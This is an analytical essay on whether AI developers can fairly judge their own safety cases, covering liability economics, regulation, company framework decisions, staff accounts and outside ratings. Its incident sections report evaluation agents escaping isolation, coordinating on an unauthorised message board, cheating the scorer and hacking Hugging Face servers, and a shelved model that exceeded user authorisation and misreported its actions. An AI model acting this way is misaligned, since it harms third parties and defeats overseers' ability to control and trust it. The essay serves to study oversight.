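Competition can also stop developers from taking precautions that they would all prefer to take. Suppose two developers each decide whether to spend a few extra months testing a model and fixing what they find. The work would save each of them $300m in expected liability. If both release at the same time, early or late, each earns $2bn. If only one waits, it earns $1bn and its rival earns $3bn. Including the savings, each ends up with $2.3bn if both wait and $2bn if both rush. But both rush, because each does better by rushing whatever the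 other does. A developer that rushes gets $3bn instead of $2.3bn if its rival waits, and $2bn instead of $1.3bn if its rival rushes.

A judge with power over both developers could make them wait, and both would end up with more money. This may be part of why Anthropic and OpenAI have called for common rules. If the judge had power over only one, that developer would end up with $1.3bn and the other with $3bn. The result depends on how much a developer gains by being first. If waiting lost a developer only $200m in sales to its rival, testing would pay for itself and neither would need to be forced.

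A second problem, confirmation bias, would remain even if a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused. People who write a case for a conclusion they already expect tend to notice the evidence that supports it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) name both this bias and conflicted incentives as threats to the quality of safety cases that developers write for themselves.

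The bias can work through decisions that each look reasonable. When a result is alarming, careful staff check the test and run it again, because the test may have been faulty. A reassuring result could also come from a faulty test, but nobody reruns it because it fits what everyone expected. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a noisy test. If staff rerun the test after each failure, up to three runs in all, and accept the first pass, the chance that the model passes rises to 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

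Flawed premises can go unnoticed in the same way. Google DeepMind based its safety case on the claim that human employees under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, and inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. Barrett and colleagues looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million computers without anyone needing stealth. This doesn't prove that bias caused the omission, since an unbiased author can miss things too, and the review was not meant to measure how common the bias is.

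The reviewers' remedy was to try to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. They also recommend that reviewers form their own view of the risks before reading the developer's, and work individually before comparing notes. Reviewers who set out to find fault will have their own bias, but this is less of a problem if a third person, rather than the reviewer, judges between the two cases.

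### What might hold a developer back

These calculations depend most on the developer's 5% share of the harm, and nobody has measured the real share. In the example, an unsafe model brings the developer an expected profit of only $0.8bn, which is the $2bn gain less 24% of $5bn. If the developer stood to lose $9bn instead of $5bn, it would expect a loss. It would then want to release the safe models and hold back the unsafe ones, as society does, and it would want tests that could tell them apart. Any exposure between about $8.3bn and $50bn would have this effect, so the developer can make good decisions even if its limit doesn't exactly match society's.

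Reputational damage could easily make up the missing few billion. A developer whose model helped to cause a disaster might lose customers, investors and political goodwill worth far more than any damages a court awarded. This is a strong reply when the company is valuable and people can trace the harm to its product. It is weaker when the harm is large enough to destroy the company, because a company can't lose more than everything it has, including its reputation. It is also weaker if an accident at one developer damages the whole industry's standing, because rivals then absorb part of the loss. And a company that worries about its reputation has some reason to avoid running a test whose results might leak.

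Staff can raise the cost of an unsafe release too. Researchers with rare skills can resign, refuse to sign off or go to the press, and in the example, adding $0.8bn to the cost of an unsafe release would be enough to stop it. Developers sometimes decide not to release a model, and staff pressure may be one reason. But employees can object only to dangers they know about, so a weak test reduces the pressure from staff as well as from outsiders. Many employees also hold shares, which give them part of the gain from release.

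The law can increase a developer's exposure, although the form of liability matters. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, up to the value of its assets. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Shavell found that negligence gives companies with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful, because proper care frees them from liability. In the earlier example, the $400m safeguard saved the developer only $250m under strict liability, so the developer went without it. Under negligence, the developer faces an expected penalty of 10% × $5bn, or $500m, without the safeguard and none with it, so it buys the safeguard.

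Under a negligence rule, a court rather than the developer decides what proper care was, and it does so after the harm has happened. The rule also gives a developer that takes proper care no financial reason to consider the remaining risk when it decides whether to release at all.

A developer with $5bn to lose has little reason to buy $100bn of insurance, since 95% of the premium would cover harm it would never have paid for. A government could require the insurance, but at a fair price the premium for even a safe model would be 4% of $100bn, or $4bn, which is more than the developer's $2bn gain. The developer would then release nothing unless it could charge customers for more of the benefit they receive.

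Insurance makes companies more careful only if insurers can tell how careful the companies are. In Shavell's example, an insurer can't tell how well a nuclear utility trains its operators, so coverage reduces the utility's motive to train them. An insurer covering an AI developer could probably verify that a content filter exists, but would find it harder to verify how thoroughly the staff had tried to break it. To do that, the insurer would have to judge much of the safety case itself.

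### The incentives of an independent judge

The developer's best argument for judging its own case is that it knows its own model best. In the example, this knowledge doesn't benefit society if the developer has only $5bn to lose, because it would release every model anyway. If an outsider decided instead and mislabelled one model in ten, society would gain an average of about $1.1bn per model. If the outsider mislabelled three in ten, the gain would almost vanish. If reputation or liability gave the developer $9bn to lose, its superior knowledge would make it the better judge, and society would gain the full $1.6bn. Whether an outsider should decide therefore depends on how skewed the developer's incentives are compared with how ignorant the outsider is.

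An outsider's incentives can be skewed too. The public blames a regulator for a disaster it permitted, but rarely notices the benefits lost when it blocks a product. Suppose a regulator is blamed for all of the $100bn harm but credited with only a tenth of the $6bn gain. It will accept at most a 0.6% chance of the harm, and so will reject even the safe models. Society then gains nothing, which is better than losing $2bn on each model but worse than the $1.6bn gain a well-motivated judge would have secured. A judge that relied on developers for money or access would probably be too lenient.

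The history of American drug regulation is consistent with this pattern of blame. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) recounts that Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration much stronger powers in 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed about 106 people, and extended them in 1962, after thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects abroad. Both reforms may have been wise, but there is no comparable outcry when a useful drug arrives late.

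Henry and Ottaviani also show that an evaluator can be too strict even when it doesn't fear blame. In their analysis, a company pays for research bit by bit until it either has enough evidence for approval or gives up. If research is free and delay does no harm, a company that controls the process gets too many harmful drugs approved, whereas an evaluator that commits to a standard in advance makes no mistakes. Once research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, company control gives better results. The evaluator doesn't pay for the trials or count the company's profits, so it asks for too much evidence, and the company abandons some good drugs early.

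This is a serious argument against a demanding outside judge for AI, where a few months' delay can cost far more than the review itself. But the company in Henry and Ottaviani's analysis has less control than AI developers do. It decides when to stop its research and ask for approval, and doctors and patients can still refuse the drug. A hospital hit by a cyberattack had no chance to refuse the AI model that helped the attacker. The finding in favour of company control therefore supports letting developers decide when their evidence is ready, but gives much less support to letting them judge whether that evidence is good enough.

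Economists who have applied such reasoning directly to AI tend to recommend a combination of measures. Shavell's earlier paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that regulators know too little and liability is too easily escaped, so using regulation and liability together is generally better than relying on either. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough to produce the best outcome for society. Compulsory testing combined with liability came close if tests were cheap, even for developers that could not pay for all the harm they caused.

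In a later version, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) let the regulator act in two stages. It first decides whether a developer may release an AI system at once or must try it out in a restricted setting, then uses the results of the trial to approve or withdraw the system. This achieves the best outcome in their analysis, and it fits the table above, since the regulator controls both the gathering of evidence and the verdict. Unlike a single yes-or-no decision, a trial period also takes into account that people learn about risks over time. Acemoglu and Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually for this reason, and that companies that don't bear all the damage will not adopt it at the right pace on their own. Both papers work out what a regulator should do if it wants what is best for society, but leave open whether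 a real regulator would want that.

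## How developers have ruled on their own models, and what staff report

A developer with the incentives just described should tend to read its own rules loosely when a release is at stake. The decisions AI companies have made public since 2025 partly fit that prediction. In several cases a company relaxed or reinterpreted a rule and went ahead, but in others a company delayed or withheld a model it could have sold.

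### Rules read narrowly

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework. The complaint, as Gallagher describes it in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, is that a High classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

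According to Gallagher, OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant these safeguards only for models that can also work on their own for long periods. It added that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. Nobody outside OpenAI had the power to settle the question before the release.

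Even on OpenAI's reading, the decision was lenient. The safeguards depended on an ability the company couldn't measure, and it acted as if the ability were absent. Six months later, when OpenAI couldn't tell whether its Astra model had Critical capability in cyberattacks, it tightened its controls instead. If a company may choose how to treat missing evidence, it can get a lenient or a strict result from the same framework.

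Even a clear numeric limit can be open to interpretation. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that carries out tasks on its own. xAI could reasonably think that an honesty test matters less for a coding tool, but it announced the exception only when it needed one. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

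The case against Google is weaker. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on one reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had run further safety tests before the launch. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model. She may be right, but if Google did run the further tests, its lapse was in what it published.

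All these cases come from one group that looks for violations, so they can't show how often companies read their rules strictly.

### Rules changed

In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4, the first model it would protect under ASL-3, a stricter standard that included defences against theft of the model's files. Eight days before the launch, according to its change log, Anthropic amended its safety policy so that ASL-3 no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

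Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the policy at Anthropic since January 2025, later wrote that people had understood the standard differently. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the files, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. If so, Anthropic was partly clarifying the standard. But a security standard puts little pressure on a company if the company can decide what it means a week before having to meet it.

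Anthropic judged the same model strictly in one respect. It applied the new protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model posed little risk of helping someone build a weapon. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite considerable effort that included a randomised trial.

Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the original idea in 2023, had pushed for the revision for about a year. He took significant responsibility for it and published a long defence.

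Karnofsky mainly argued that the old commitment had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. At the next set of thresholds, the policy seemed to require defences strong enough to stop state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to build the defences in time without slowing drastically, perhaps for years. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky describing "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

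Karnofsky also backed Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, on the grounds that some competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made a similar point when he told TIME that rivals were "blazing ahead". Karnofsky expects a long period in which a developer can neither show that its models are safe nor persuade anyone else that they are dangerous. He thinks a company that stopped during that period would look alarmist, and governments would probably not follow.

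Karnofsky thinks policies work best when they set ambitious but achievable goals. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with weapons, because it made this a shared goal for many teams with other priorities. The later goals were too remote to create urgency. He also expects risk reports to be more honest when a bad finding no longer forces the company to stop.

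In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher cites them and concludes that the old policy failed because it bound Anthropic alone, not because its requirements were wrong. She adds that Anthropic had written a separate, much thinner document to comply with California's law, so the promise it dropped was never legally binding. Another critic accused Karnofsky of shirking responsibility over government regulation.

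Karnofsky accepts much of this, including that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing, and that the public can't leave safety to the companies. He and Gallagher differ over what to do about the pressure. Anthropic reduced it by removing the consequence of a bad finding. The alternative is to keep the consequence and have somebody else make the finding. Karnofsky doesn't object to that in principle, since the regulation he would recommend resembles drug approval, with developers arguing to a government that their risks are low. His defence is about what one company should promise before such regulation exists.

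### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested several judgements OpenAI had made about risks inside its own laboratory. OpenAI had been running a difficult cybersecurity evaluation on unreleased models in environments it believed were isolated. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used weaker safeguards than in its products because it wanted to learn what the models could do. The aim was sensible, but the weaker safeguards made the company depend heavily on the isolation.

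According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was its largest reinforcement learning runs and the internal use of its best models. It did not monitor every training run or test in which models used tools.

Staff then missed several warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team made repairs and the evaluations resumed. The leaders handling the outage either didn't know about the message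 exchange or didn't grasp its significance.

The agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

These errors seem to have come more from poor communication than from commercial pressure. But in each case, people who worked for the developer decided what risk was acceptable, with no outsider to question them. An independent judge with authority only over releases would not have helped, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. OpenAI seems to have protected its products better than its laboratory, since it believes that its product safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

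OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, to examine the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments had used the unauthorised message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary of the same title that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

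OpenAI's own inquiry helps explain why. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings, so it had misjudged its training as well as its containment.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings in May, June and early July came before that period, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's account of how its staff handled them. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong still objected to the "extremely restrictive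 terms" of the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

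A second incident tested the new rules on 20 September, when a model in training got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. If this was a top-priority alert, the system worked as planned and the staff were slow to act. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluations and the use of tools for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place.

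### Decisions to hold back

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

In the same period, OpenAI made its strictest classification to date. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It confirmed the classification on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), after the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI at first limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, and warned ordinary customers that extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

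OpenAI had a commercial reason to rate Astra's capability High rather than Critical. It chose Critical, but in the same announcement it ruled in its own favour by finding that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI decided what safeguards a Critical model needed, built them, tested them and judged them adequate, all within 25 days of first saying that the model might be Critical.

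OpenAI's evidence showed a clear improvement over Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, leaving other filters to catch them. OpenAI did not estimate in the announcement how much risk remained after all the filters, or state how much would have been too much, so readers can't tell how close it came to refusing the release.

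The UK's AI Security Institute, however, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, Mint reports. This finding and OpenAI's could both be correct, because a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date" therefore depended partly on which tests it used.

*OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. In internal tests the model sometimes went beyond what users had authorised and did not accurately tell them what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's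 head of safety systems, as saying that safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off". The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

This is the clearest case of a developer ruling against its own product, although OpenAI may have given up less than it seems. It already had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only the extra revenue a better model would have brought. Customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so the faults made the product worse as well as less safe. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. The Alabama attorney general had subpoenaed it over the Hugging Face incident in August, according to Axios, and other state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

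Nobody knows what an independent judge would have decided about the same models. One might have blocked GPT-6 Astra, approved it sooner, or reached OpenAI's decision for the same reasons. Outsiders also don't know how many decisions there have been in total, including any that weren't published. Companies have good reason to announce that they withheld a model for safety, but much less reason to announce that they released one over a safety team's objections.

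### What staff report

Employees can see some of what companies don't disclose, but those who speak publicly aren't typical. Satisfied staff rarely publish their reasons for staying. Former employees may be unusually worried or aggrieved, or may have joined a competitor, while current employees often hold shares and have signed confidentiality agreements. Knowing what each person could observe therefore helps readers judge their account.

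Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems more capable than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He knew firsthand what his team had asked for and received. His claim about the company's priorities involves more judgement, and he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor. He did not allege that any particular released model was unsafe.

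Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth, which is good evidence that he was sincere. He also told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without first getting approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. He had heard this from others, but Microsoft, after first denying it, acknowledged that the tests had begun before the board reviewed them. This allegation matters more here than his general loss of trust because it concerns a particular approval and Microsoft confirmed it.

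Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's leaders on how ready the company and the world were for highly capable AI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He had a wide view of the company's planning, but he was forecasting how it would handle future systems rather than reporting a bad decision about an existing one. He said he was leaving partly to publish more freely.

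Adler led work at OpenAI on testing models for dangerous capabilities and left at the end of 2024. He has since argued that companies shouldn't grade their own homework, a phrase Gallagher borrows. He had been gone for more than a year when he concluded that OpenAI had misread its framework in applying it to GPT-5.3-Codex. His experience helps him understand the framework, but he based that conclusion on published documents that anyone can check.

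Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers see a meaningful chance that their products will wipe out humanity. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, reports that METR's findings about the Hugging Face incident had shocked him. Coxon was therefore reacting partly to public information about a different company. His resignation is evidence of what some researchers believe, but it is little evidence of how Anthropic judges its own models.

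Some of these worries are common among current employees of AI companies. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, as saying that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development. She guessed that this was 8–10% of the staff of the leading laboratories. The signatories were also self-selected, but a group that large would be much harder to dismiss as a few disgruntled people. The petition concerned the pace of the whole industry, so it doesn't show that the signatories thought their own employers had approved unsafe models.

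### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October 2026. All three had been closely involved in the company's dealings with outsiders over safety or in calls for slower development.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Hindustan Times, the scope of METR's work caused friction inside the company. Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Balesni was working with other companies to preserve the ability to monitor AI models by reading the reasoning they write out as they work. He and Korbak feared that new designs would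 hide more of that reasoning.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a technique of this kind. OpenAI began investigating the leak and asked the three researchers to unlock their phones. Its investigators suspected that the source was Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the METR and Redwood report. Balesni and Korbak had messaged with him on Signal, an encrypted app, and some of the researchers had set messages to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and the three say they never shared any outside the company.

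Accounts differ on why OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang. In Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak recalls hearing that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He says nobody gave him details or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his post on X, which says OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, and she says she reported having opened a sensitive message by mistake.

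OpenAI says that the three researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says that it found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. A spokeswoman said that using Signal was not the only reason for the dismissals and that OpenAI did not object to Wang's email access in itself. The company has not said publicly what information the three mishandled.

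Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can raise a legitimate concern and also break a confidentiality rule, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, grants that OpenAI may have good reasons for staying silent about the details, but he starts out sceptical because of earlier cases. In one of them, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers and was really fired for warning the board about security. These cases justify some suspicion, but they don't show what happened in 2026.

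The dismissals matter for outside evaluators even if OpenAI's account is accurate. An evaluator who spends a few days inside a company relies on employees to explain which records exist and what they mean. The company decides which of those explanations count as sensitive information, and it can dismiss an employee who shares too much. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders. He and the other two are interested parties, and nobody has independently measured the effect on staff.

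The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to withdraw from outside oversight. That has not happened so far. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with outside assessors, including METR. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers urged the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to preserve open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts. They also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that staff would not have to guess what they were allowed to say.

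## Ratings of the frameworks by outside organizations

Some outside organisations judge AI companies mainly by what the companies publish, so they depend less on employees who may be afraid to talk. They give each company a score or grade but don't rule on particular releases.

Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to grade frameworks in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), when only four companies had published one. They hoped that public grades would start a "race to the top", since many AI companies want to look responsible. Their rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. The criteria cover whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check.

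The rubric is difficult to apply. To grade a framework's credibility, graders must follow the company's reasoning from its threat models, thresholds, tests and safeguards to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable, and decide whether evidence supports each step. To grade its robustness, they look for safety margins and for backups in case a test misses something. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung suggested grading through surveys of researchers, workshops after which graders could revise their grades, or audits with access to confidential information. They conceded that few people could make these judgements credibly. According to SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, the three proposed the rubric without applying it.

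SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have since published their own ratings, and SaferAI in particular asks questions that are easier to answer.

### How SaferAI scores a framework

In a study for SaferAI, revised in March 2026, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria. In an earlier paper, SaferAI had adapted these criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall under four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them (which includes setting a limit on risk), treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks.

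SaferAI gives each framework one of seven marks on each criterion: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0%, and a commitment worded "we will" earns more than one worded "we may consider". One researcher marked the first three dimensions and another marked governance, then two others reviewed everything. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 marks, along with the passages it relied on.

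Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, was third with 24%, and Cohere was last with 8%. The median score was 18%.

SaferAI also calculated the score a hypothetical developer would get by copying the best-scoring clause on every criterion. The study's abstract gives this score as 54%, its results section as 51%, and an appendix as 52%. Each figure is about three times the median, which suggests that most companies could improve a great deal by adopting commitments their peers have already made.

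This is more convincing for governance, where the imaginary developer would score 75%, than for risk analysis and evaluation, where it would score 28%. SaferAI's explanation is that a company can copy board committees and auditors from banking or aviation, but methods for setting a limit on AI risk may not exist yet.

### From a quotation to a score

OpenAI's mark for setting a limit shows how the scoring works. SaferAI looks for a risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. Its glossary gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of causing over $500m in economic damage. The closest passage in OpenAI's framework is its definition of severe harm: "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions. SaferAI asks three questions about such a passage and gives them equal weight:

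1. Does the company describe its limit, at least in words? OpenAI gets 50%. It describes a bad outcome, but doesn't explicitly link it to its capability thresholds or specify how many thousands of people.
2. Does it attach probabilities to the outcomes? OpenAI gets 10% for showing some awareness of measurement.
3. Does it express the limit entirely in numbers, as severity multiplied by probability? OpenAI gets 0%, as does every other company.

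The average is 20%, which makes up four-fifths of the mark for setting a tolerance. The remaining fifth depends on whether the company consulted the public or regulators, and whether it justified any departure from the norms of other industries. OpenAI got 0% for both, so its mark is

0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 0% = 16%.

Only Meta did better, with 22%.

Setting a risk tolerance accounts for less than 9% of a company's total score from SaferAI. If OpenAI adopted a fully numerical limit, its total would rise by less than six points. The limit wouldn't have to be strict, because SaferAI scores whether a company has made a commitment, not whether the commitment is a good one. A company that openly accepted a 10% chance of a million deaths every year could get full marks on all three questions. It would lose less than one point of its total for failing to justify a looser limit than other industries use.

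Anthropic and OpenAI each got 75% for clearly describing how they make release decisions, although their own executives make them. A commitment to outside auditors is worth at most 2.5% of the total score, and none of the 65 criteria covers whether an outside body can stop a release. All twelve companies got 0% on the criterion for promising to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

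### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute grades companies rather than documents. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains until 3 June 2026, using published material, benchmark results and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered.

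Seven experts then graded the companies in each domain, explained their grades in writing, and decided how to weight each indicator. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+ (2.66 on the American scale, where an A is 4). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

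The letter grades make some small differences look large. OpenAI fell from the C+ it held in the previous edition, missing that grade by only 0.02 points. If all seven experts graded all six domains and each grade counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three of those 42 grades had been one step higher, such as a C+ instead of a C.

The overall grade also covers subjects such as watermarking and user privacy, which have little to do with whether a release carries too much risk of catastrophe. The safety frameworks domain, which has four indicators, is the closest to that question. Anthropic led it with a B−, and DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− even though neither has published a framework, which the Future of Life Institute says is largely due to Chinese regulation.

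Alongside the grades, the institute recommends changes to who holds authority at some companies. It wants OpenAI to make its thresholds externally enforceable and remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group. The institute couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, so it wants the company to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits.

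Most of this would leave the decision with the company. If OpenAI's leaders could no longer overrule the Safety Advisory Group, the final say would pass to colleagues they appoint. That would still matter, because the group could then block a release. External enforcement would go further, but someone would need the power to enforce. The Future of Life Institute makes a similar complaint about the companies' proposals for a coordinated pause, which don't specify who would adjudicate.

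### Where the rankings agree

Five companies appear in both ratings.

| Company | SaferAI's score for the framework | Institute's grade for safety frameworks | Institute's overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The order is the same except for Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI noticed the same difference when an earlier edition of the index came out. It attributed Meta's lead in its own scores to more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, whereas Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". It also noted that the index covers a company's research and its reports on individual models. This broader coverage can't fully explain the difference, because Google DeepMind also leads in the index's grades for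 safety frameworks alone. But Meta leads by only one point in SaferAI's scores, so the difference needs little explanation.

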